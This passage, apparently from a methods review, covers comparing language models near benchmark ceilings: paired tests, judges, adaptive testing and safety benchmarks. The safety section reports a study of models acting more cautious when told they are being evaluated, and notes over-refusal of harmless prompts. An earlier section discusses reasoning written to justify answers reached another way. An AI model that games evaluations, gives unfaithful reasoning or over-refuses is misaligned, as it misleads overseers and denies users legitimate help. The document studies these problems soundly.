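| Kimi-VL | 34.1% | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 33.8% | 30.4% | 27.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 23.5% | 49.9% | 7.2% |

Removing the image lowered the score for seven models and raised it for three. Random choice would score 18.7%, so the strongest models can answer most of these questions from the text alone. Qwen3.5-27B narrowly beats GPT-6 Astra with the image but trails it by 12 points without the image. The image adds about 1.1 logits for both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B, and about 0.4 for GPT-6 Astra. The scores with the image are the right ones for comparing how accurately models assign labels, but they are misleading about which model makes the most use of a diagram.

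Liang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison without the image. Many of the questions refer to a region of the image, so removing it can also make the question unclear, which may explain part of the fall.

The weakest model's score seems to have little to do with grounding. InternVL3.5-8B did much better without the image, and reordering the candidates cut its score to 7.2%, well below random choice. Reordering moved most models' scores by 2.5 points or less.

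Liang and colleagues also tried a rule that involves no AI, which assigns each label to the nearest candidate in the diagram. On the 1,639 questions where the rule applies, it scored 76.8%, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.4% and the 9B and 4B versions scored 51.8% and 49.0%. On the 394 of these questions where the rule fails, Qwen3.5-27B still scored 73.2%, against 18.8% for random choice. So Qwen3.5-27B does more than pick the nearest object, although it could be using some other shortcut.

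A model that assigns labels correctly may also still not use them correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash assigned 92% of the labels to the right object even on the problems it solved wrongly. The models solved the problems and answered the label questions in separate conversations, so a correct label does not show what a model relied on to solve the problem.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

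A step score measures whether written reasoning is valid, not whether it is faithful to what the model relied on. If the model actually added 50 and 60 to get 110 in the first bicycle response, its reasoning was faithful but invalid. Reasoning would be valid but unfaithful if a model remembered the answer from its training data and then wrote out a flawless derivation.

Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should examine reasoning because accuracy doesn't show how a model got its answer. A model can answer correctly by recalling a memorised text, associating words in the question with words in an option, or working through the problem. These methods will fail on different new questions, and to fix a failure, a developer needs to know where it began.

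They also have a theoretical reason for thinking that written steps matter. They define reasoning as a search in which each step, and the decision to stop, depends on earlier results. A language model does a limited amount of sequential computation for each piece of text it produces, so it cannot carry out a search of unlimited length in a single piece. It can continue the search by writing down partial results and reading them back. On this view, the text is part of the computation. The argument is persuasive for long problems, but it shows only that a model needs somewhere to store its progress. The stored text need not mean the same thing to the model as it does to a reader, and a short problem may need no stored text.

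One objection is that researchers could study the model's internal states instead. Nwadike and colleagues accept that reasoning can happen internally, but point out that developers of many leading systems do not release the weights or activations that outsiders would need.

A more serious objection is that a model may compose its written reasoning to justify an answer it reached in some other way. In some experiments, researchers paraphrased the reasoning, cut it short or inserted errors, and the answers often stayed the same. One reply is that some tests of faithfulness are too strict because they expect a model to mention everything that influenced it. A hint can affect the written steps, and through them the answer, without the model naming it. On this view, faithfulness is something to measure and improve, not a condition that reasoning must meet before anyone studies it.

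That reply works for a developer improving one model, but it is weaker for an evaluator comparing two. If one model's written steps determine its answers and the other's mostly describe answers reached another way, equal step scores do not mean equal reasoning. The evaluator would need to test each model's faithfulness before using the scores to predict performance on new problems. An engineer who only wants to reuse the written steps can ignore this, because the steps only need to be valid.

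The usual faithfulness test, which alters a written step to see whether the answer changes too, also has a problem much like the perceptibility confound. If someone changes the spring figure in the bicycle response to 80, a careful model might recheck the chart, reject the 80 and still answer 40, but a model that ignored its own notes would answer 40 as well. Removing the chart before the model continues would help distinguish the two, because the careful model would then have to rely on its notes.

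A model that writes little reasoning leaves all of these scores with little to read.

### Scores with a ceiling of their own

Some reasoning scores are closer to their maximum than accuracy is. *MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions about images. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the steps a good solution needs, and people checked and corrected them. A text-only LLM judge then compared each model's reasoning with those steps. One of the scores, the hallucination-free score, falls when the judge finds invented or mistaken content.

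The hallucination-free scores ranged from 90.0% to 95.7%, while accuracy ranged from 50.8% to 70.6%, so accuracy does not always approach its ceiling first. In logits, the two spreads are similar, at about 0.9 and 0.85, but the hallucination-free spread is harder to detect because the scores are near their ceiling. If the hallucination-free score behaved like a share of right answers, an evaluator would need about 320 questions per model to reliably separate the best from the worst, compared with about 90 for accuracy. On video questions, which only five of the models answered, the hallucination-free scores ranged from 87.7% to 96.5%.

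These scores may be high partly because the judge cannot see the images and looks for hallucinations at the expected steps. Elsewhere in its reasoning, a model could describe an object that is not in the picture without losing marks.

The same study's F1 score spreads the models out much more, but largely because the judge read different kinds of text for different models. F1 combines precision, here the share of a model's steps that match the expected ones, with recall, another name for coverage. For some models, the judge read the reasoning text produced before the answer. That text is hidden for GPT-5, o3 and the two Gemini models, so the researchers asked them to explain their steps in the answer instead.

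| Model | Text that the judge read | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | Reasoning before the answer | 70.6% | 23.4% | 58.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning before the answer | 61.2% | 21.9% | 56.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5 | Steps in the answer | 67.9% | 39.6% | 59.2% | 46.2% |
| o3 | Steps in the answer | 65.6% | 37.5% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

GPT-5 scores 14 points higher than Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking on F1 because its precision is higher. It is slightly less accurate and covers almost the same share of the expected steps. A model that is still working on a problem tries ideas, repeats itself and checks its work, and most of that does not match a short list of necessary steps. An explanation written for a reader leaves it out. All four models with hidden reasoning have higher F1 scores than all ten of the others, so the ranking reflects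 the difference between these two kinds of text more than how well the models reason.

Human graders don't always separate models either. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people each rated ten systems' answers to 62 open-ended questions, giving 29,140 ratings. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched an expert-checked reference answer. The researchers converted the ratings into a deviation score from 0% (a perfect match) to 100% (the worst possible).

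Eight of the systems, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, had deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. Failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists, so Aledhari and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a chosen size. They ruled out a gap of more than 5 points for all 28 pairs of these systems, and a gap of more than 3 points for 24 of the pairs.

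The score separates the two best systems from the other eight, which are tied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had deviations of 47.0% and 49.4%, about 30 points better than the rest, and differed little from each other. Aledhari and colleagues call the cluster of eight a ceiling, but its average ratings were only 1.8 to 1.9 out of 5, so these systems are crowded near the bottom of the scale.

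That 30-point gap may not be a real difference in quality. The ratings measure how close an answer is to one reference answer, so a correct answer that chose different points or a different order could get a low mark. Aledhari and colleagues argue that a simple effect of style does not explain the gap, because it ranged from 0 to 73 points between questions whose reference answers had the same style. But answers can differ more in style and emphasis on some questions than on others, which could also make the gap vary. The participants collected the answers themselves before rating them with the names removed, so some may have recognised which system wrote which answer.

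### Checks to run before trusting a ranking

The judge is the easiest part to check. An evaluator can have a second judge, from a different developer, mark the same responses, and can repeat the marking with the same judge and with the order of the responses changed. If model A leads model B by 6 points and changing the judge moves that gap by 8, the lead is not established. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how often judges err on the same responses, as well as their accuracy and biases. It also recommends recording verdicts that the software could not read, because giving them a default mark can shift a score unnoticed.

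People should also mark several responses from each model. If they marked responses from only one, it would be impossible to tell whether the judge favours that model's style.

Next, an evaluator could plant errors by changing one bar reading in each correct bicycle response and checking whether the score falls. Rewording a response without changing its content should not change the score. Gull and colleagues ran tests of this kind on EngTrace and found that their programs missed every inverted formula.

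Changing the question can test the model's reasoning in a similar way. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) lists three things to look for. The reasoning should respond to changes that matter and stay stable under those that do not, the part that changes should match what the evaluator altered, and the pattern should hold across many similar cases. Renaming the bicycle shop should not change the reasoning in substance. Raising the autumn bar should change the autumn reading, the second total and the difference, but not the spring and summer readings. If a model gets a high step score but its steps do not change with the chart in this way, the score is not measuring how it reads charts.

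For a grounding score, the evaluator should also run the test without the image and report what a simple rule scores, as Liang and colleagues did. If the test uses edited images, it needs a companion test on unedited ones. Every model's score should come from the same kind of text, either the reasoning before the answer or an explanation in the answer, and the evaluator should report how long that text is.

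Another useful check is to compare the reasoning scores on only the questions that both models answered correctly. A model that gives more wrong answers will tend to have a lower reasoning score, so a gap that disappears on this subset provides no information beyond accuracy. Near the ceiling, this restriction excludes few questions. Two models with 97% and 98% accuracy must both be right on at least 95% of the questions.

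## How should models be compared when a benchmark is near its ceiling?

Two models may tie near the top of a benchmark because both have mastered the task, because they are equally good without having mastered it, or because the test is too coarse to show that one is better. A buyer can safely choose on price or speed if both have mastered the task, but a test that is too coarse may hide the difference the buyer cares about.

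A confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores helps show whether the models are about equal or the test is too imprecise to separate them. Suppose both models score 97%, and on 4% of the questions exactly one of them is right. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval is plus or minus 1.2 points, so a buyer who doesn't mind a 2-point difference can treat the models as equal. With 200 questions, it is plus or minus 2.8 points, which is too wide for that buyer to draw the same conclusion. Finding out whether the models have mastered the task requires reading the remaining mistakes. If most of them come from faulty or ambiguous questions, the models have almost nothing left to gain on that test.

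A model can score high on a benchmark and still do poorly at the task the benchmark is meant to measure. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on identifying which function a user's request calls for, such as the alarm function for a request to set an alarm for 7am. On SNIPS, an older dataset with only seven functions, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80%. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS, but 25.0% on MASSIVE, which has 60 functions, and 14.4% on MTOP, which has 117. Its overall score across eight datasets was about 0.2 (the paper gives both 0.208 and 0.192), while the best model's was 0.66.

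BLOOM-7B might be good enough for a gadget with seven commands, but someone who chose it for a full voice assistant because of its SNIPS score would regret it. Readers can't detect this problem from the gap between the best and worst scores. SNIPS has the widest range of any dataset in the study, from 0.2% to 99.8%, probably because a few models failed to give a usable label.

### Counting the questions on which models differ

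Before paying for a new test, an evaluator can learn more from the existing one. Suppose that, on the same 1,000 questions, model A gets 40 wrong and model B gets 25 wrong, including 15 that both get wrong.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 950 | 10 |
| A wrong | 25 | 15 |

The two models' accuracies are 96.0% and 97.5%. An ordinary unpaired test, which treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions, gives a standard error of 0.79 points for the 1.5-point gap. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good, is about 0.06, so the gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

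McNemar's test uses only the 35 questions that exactly one model got right. If the models were equally accurate, each should get about half of these right, but B got 25 and A got 10. The test statistic is (25 − 10)² / 35 ≈ 6.4, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

The two tests give different results because the unpaired test allows for the possibility that one model got harder questions, which can't have happened here because both models answered the same ones. Near the ceiling, the variance of an error count is roughly the count itself. The unpaired test therefore compares the gap of 15 errors with the square root of 40 + 25, or about 8.1, while the paired test compares it with the square root of 25 + 10, or about 5.9. The 15 errors the models share add to the uncertainty only in the unpaired test.

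Pairing helps more when the two models fail more of the same questions. If their errors were independent, they would have only about one in common, and the paired and unpaired tests would both give a p-value of about 0.06. If A failed every question that B failed and 15 others, the paired test's p-value would be below 0.0001.

With so few disagreements, a stricter version of the test is safer. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would give a p-value of 0.018 in this example. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, calculates the exact probability by treating each of the 35 disagreements as a fair coin toss, which would give 0.017.

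Error counts are also easier to interpret than accuracies here. A's accuracy is 1.5 points lower than B's, which means A makes 60% more mistakes. Over 100,000 requests of the same kind, that would be 4,000 mistakes instead of 2,500. The counts also show how little evidence the comparison rests on. If the answer key were wrong on five of the 25 questions that only B got right, and A's answers to those five were correct, fixing the key would change the result from 25 against 10 to 20 against 15, and the p-value would rise to 0.40. Because five faulty questions in 1,000 would be enough to make the difference statistically insignificant, someone should read all 35 questions that only one model got right before announcing a winner.

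*PolyRoute* gives a formula for the smallest gap that a paired test can reliably detect. At the 5% significance level it becomes

smallest gap = 2.8 × √(d / n)

where n is the number of questions and d is the share on which exactly one model is right. For the example, this is 1.7 points, so the test was lucky to detect a gap of 1.5. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting it would need about 1,220 questions, compared with about 2,190 for each model in an unpaired test.

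The same formula explains a tie on MASSIVE. The five best models scored between 68.6% and 71.8%, far from the ceiling, and Ganesh and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of them on 500 questions. The smallest p-value was 0.14, for a gap of 15 questions, which implies that those two models disagreed on about a fifth of the test. At that rate of disagreement, a 500-question test can reliably detect only gaps of about 5.6 points or more, so it is too small to rank these models.

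Pairing costs nothing if the evaluator has kept each model's result on every question. It is impossible with a leaderboard that publishes only percentages.

### More runs or more questions

If the paired test still shows a tie, the evaluator needs more data. One way to get it is to run each question again or generate new versions of it, as EngTrace does with its 15 versions of each engineering problem.

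Rerunning the same questions reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs. In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) turned a detective board game into a test with 37 questions about 11 cases, and an LLM judge gave each answer from 0 to 3 points. They estimated that a model's average score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.08. Having only 37 questions adds a standard error of 0.15, and the two combine to 0.17. Running the test five times would reduce the total only to about 0.15. Doubling the number of questions would reduce it to about 0.12 for less than half the cost of five runs, although writing good new cases is harder than rerunning the test.

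Reruns are more useful for comparing two models than these figures suggest. When both models answer the same questions, some of the uncertainty from the choice of questions cancels out, as in McNemar's test, so variation between runs makes up a larger share of the remaining uncertainty.

New versions of a question also test whether a model can solve a type of problem reliably, but they are not independent evidence. Suppose the 1,000 questions in the earlier example were 100 tasks in ten versions each. The 25 errors that only A made could all come from three tasks, and the ten that only B made could all come from one. The comparison would then depend on four tasks, split three to one, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time.

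*Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), which tests whether models can edit executable programs directly, draws 500 pairs of runs for each model from only 100 tasks. The study notes that McNemar's test wrongly treats these pairs as independent, so it also reports how many tasks improved and how many got worse. An evaluator could instead compare the models task by task, as Gull and colleagues did with EngTrace's templates.

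### Writing harder questions

Adding more questions of the same kind helps little if the models get nearly all of them right. For this reason, researchers at Fudan University and the Chinese company Tencent built *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese-language logic benchmark. They first gave three leading models 200 questions from each of seven existing logic tests. The table compares these results with results on the main part of the new benchmark.

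| Benchmark | Best minus worst, in points | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperLogic-Base | 32.0 | 51.8% | 45.6% | 77.6% |
| Multi-LogiEval | 12.0 | 69.0% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| LogicBench | 9.5 | 77.5% | 81.0% | 87.0% |
| DivLogicEval | 3.0 | 79.5% | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| ZebraLogic | 1.5 | 98.5% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| FOLIO | 1.5 | 84.5% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| SATBench | 1.0 | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
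| TruthQuest | 0.5 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

The three models are within three points of each other on five of the seven existing tests, but only three of those five are near the ceiling. Scores on the other two, FOLIO and DivLogicEval, are around 85% and 80%, which is closer to stagnation than saturation. Harder questions may not be the right fix for FOLIO, because *HyperLogic* cites an audit that found errors in 42.5% of its translations of sentences into formal logic. Correcting the labels changed models' accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

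Students with some training in logic wrote 228 short problems for HyperLogic. AI agents then rewrote these with more branches, misleading details and sub-questions, but did not solve them. Two other agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, separately translated each finished problem into a formal model, and logic software calculated the answers. A human expert checked the translations, and the developers released a problem only if both corrected versions gave the same answers. This method can produce problems that the models writing them may not be able to solve.

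Seven models scored between 83.9% and 89.8% on the students' problems and between 44.6% and 77.6% on the 195 rewritten ones. A rewritten problem counts as correct only if all its sub-questions are, but this rule does not explain the wider spread. The share of sub-questions answered correctly also ranges widely, from 67.2% to 92.6%. That is a gap of about 1.8 logits, compared with 0.5 on the students' problems, so the harder questions did more than move the same difference away from the ceiling.

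The rewritten problems may also test a different ability from the students' problems. Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors came from leaving out possible cases or including impossible ones. These errors matter more in a long problem with many possibilities. Claude Opus 5 ranked fifth of the seven models on the students' problems and second on the rewritten ones.

Some of the spread in scores has less to do with logic. GLM-5.3 reached its output limit without a readable answer in 99 of 585 attempts. Its accuracy was 45.6% overall and about 55% on the remaining attempts. The two highest-scoring models also translated the problems for the answer key. The expert looked for misreadings that both might share, but the developers clarified or removed ambiguous problems, and the remaining ones may fit how those two models interpret them. Neither point is likely to explain a lead of more than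 16 points over the third model.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are only 3.4 points apart on the new test. If they disagree on a fifth of the problems, the test's 195 problems can reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more, so a buyer choosing between them is not much better off than before.

Questions can also be so hard that low scores hide differences between models, just as scores near the ceiling do. On HyperLogic-Hard, a second set of 100 problems, no model exceeded 16% when answering directly, and several scored 5% or less. Allowing the models to write and run code raised their scores to between 20.7% and 55.7%. This made the set useful again, but as a test of solving problems with tools.

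Harder questions take a lot of work to write and check, and a lot of compute to run. The seven models' median reasoning length ranged from about 15,000 to 53,000 tokens per rewritten problem. A new benchmark also has no past results for comparison with older models, and since older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, it will probably need replacing too.

### Choosing questions to suit each model

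Many benchmarks already contain hard questions among thousands of easy ones. An adaptive test finds them by choosing each question based on how the model did on earlier ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method from educational testing.

One adaptive testing method uses the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination (how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones) with item response theory. Every new model gets the same first question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability, until it has asked a set number of questions. A correct answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier one.

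Hofmann and colleagues tried this on versions of six language models saved at different points in training. They measured how much a model's rank differed between two benchmarks that test similar abilities. They also measured how steadily scores rose during training, on a scale where 1 means scores never fell.

| Method | Rank error, 50 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Steady rise, 50 questions | Steady rise, 500 questions |
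|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 15.2 | 9.1 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Random questions, estimated ability | 11.1 | 8.4 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Adaptive questions, estimated ability | 8.8 | 8.3 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

With 50 questions, the adaptive test cuts the rank error by more than 40% compared with plain accuracy, but with 500 the advantage is less than a point. Weighting questions by difficulty and discrimination, even without adaptive selection, accounts for more than half of the improvement at 50 questions (middle row).

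The method can also delay saturation. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag questions fluctuated with no clear trend, while its ability estimated from 500 adaptively chosen questions kept rising. Treating the rise as real improvement assumes that more training makes a model better, which is reasonable within one training run. The result is weaker evidence that the method would correctly order two finished models from different developers.

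An adaptive test also largely avoids faulty questions, which tend to be poor at separating strong models from weak ones. Using a set of known errors in MMLU, Hofmann and colleagues found that random samples of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 for adaptive samples.

But adaptive selection helps little if a model would get even the hardest question in the pool right 95% of the time, because its answer to any question would then give little information about its ability. The difficulty estimates also depend on the models used to make them. Questions that none of the 102 models could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the estimates don't show which of them are harder for a model stronger than all 102. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly.

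Another drawback of adaptive testing is that two models may answer different questions, which rules out McNemar's test. The evaluator has to compare two ability estimates instead, and trust the curve used to produce them, which assumes that one ability governs every question. A paired test on a fixed set of hard questions is easier to check, and is probably the better choice for a single important decision between two models. Adaptive testing makes more sense for a developer who tests new versions every week.

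### Separate scores for separate skills

Two models with the same average may be good at different things, as OpenBuddy and Smaug were. A profile of scores by skill can reveal this without harder questions, and can also reveal differences between models that do not tie. Ganesh and colleagues added typing errors to the MASSIVE requests. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean text, fell 11.7 points, from 71.8% to about 60%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell only 1.3 points, from 62.4% to about 61%. A lead of more than 9 points disappeared, which would matter to a company whose customers type on their phones. The researchers used only one random set of typos, so the exact figures could change with another.

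A profile leaves fewer questions for each skill. *PolyRoute* has about 26 questions in each language. If two systems disagreed on a quarter of them, the gap would have to be about 34 points to be reliably detectable at the 1% level. Testing many skills also produces false alarms. Two equally good models compared on ten independent skills at the 5% level have a 40% chance of appearing to differ on at least one. An evaluator should therefore pick the few skills that matter to the user before looking at the results, and give each enough questions.

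### Safety tests have ceilings too

Developers and regulators use safety benchmarks to judge whether models refuse harmful requests, and most recent models score well on some of them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts in Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 human-written attempts to provoke harmful responses. The models' estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and two models with safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by nearly five units on this scale.

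The error counts already show most of this. Those two scores mean 43 unsafe responses and one, a large difference that is lost only when both are rounded to "over 95%". The ability estimates also rank models almost exactly as the safety scores do, with a correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. Neither measure is precise for the safest models. A model's second unsafe response in 1,000 lowers its log-odds of a safe response by 0.7, so the order of the safest few can depend on one or two prompts.

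Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed a larger collection of eight benchmarks and 192 models, and also found that nearly every model passes the easy prompts and nearly every model fails the hardest. About ten adaptively chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's score on each of three benchmarks, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The advantage shrank on longer tests, and with 50 prompts random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

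Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' more important finding for comparing models is that safety involves several distinct abilities. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models, while a single factor explained 47%. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests that only look dangerous. Two models could both score 99% on HarmBench even if one refuses with good judgement and the other refuses almost anything that sounds alarming. Averaging the benchmarks would partly hide this difference, so they recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

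A model may also get a high safety score because it behaves differently when tested. To simulate this, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When a model was extra cautious only on certain prompts, its answers formed an unlikely pattern, such as passing hard prompts while failing easy ones, and a statistical check caught at least 80% of these cases. When the model was cautious on every prompt, the check caught only 35% of cases, because the answers looked like those of a safer model. Comparing the score with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of these cases. A model trained to hide such behaviour might be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

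### What a saturated test is still good for

A test that can no longer rank the best models may still rank smaller ones. On *Watson & Holmes*, OpenAI's o3-pro scored 2.14 and GPT-5 scored 2.10, and the highest achievable score was at least 2.45. Leelawat and Griffin expected the best models to close that gap by the end of 2026, but expected the test to stay useful for small, cheap models, which had much more room to improve. GPT-5 mini scored 1.30, GPT-5 nano 0.87 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.50.

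A tie can be useful to a buyer. GPT-5 scored almost the same as o3-pro on the test and cost about an eighth as much to run. Someone with similar work could reasonably choose GPT-5 without knowing which model is slightly better.

Old tests also let researchers compare new models with earlier ones, which is the main reason Ganesh and colleagues give for keeping SNIPS. They can reveal faults cheaply, too, before a developer spends money on a harder test. If a model made 10 errors on a 1,000-question test last month and its new version makes 50, something has probably gone wrong, perhaps only in how the software reads its answers.
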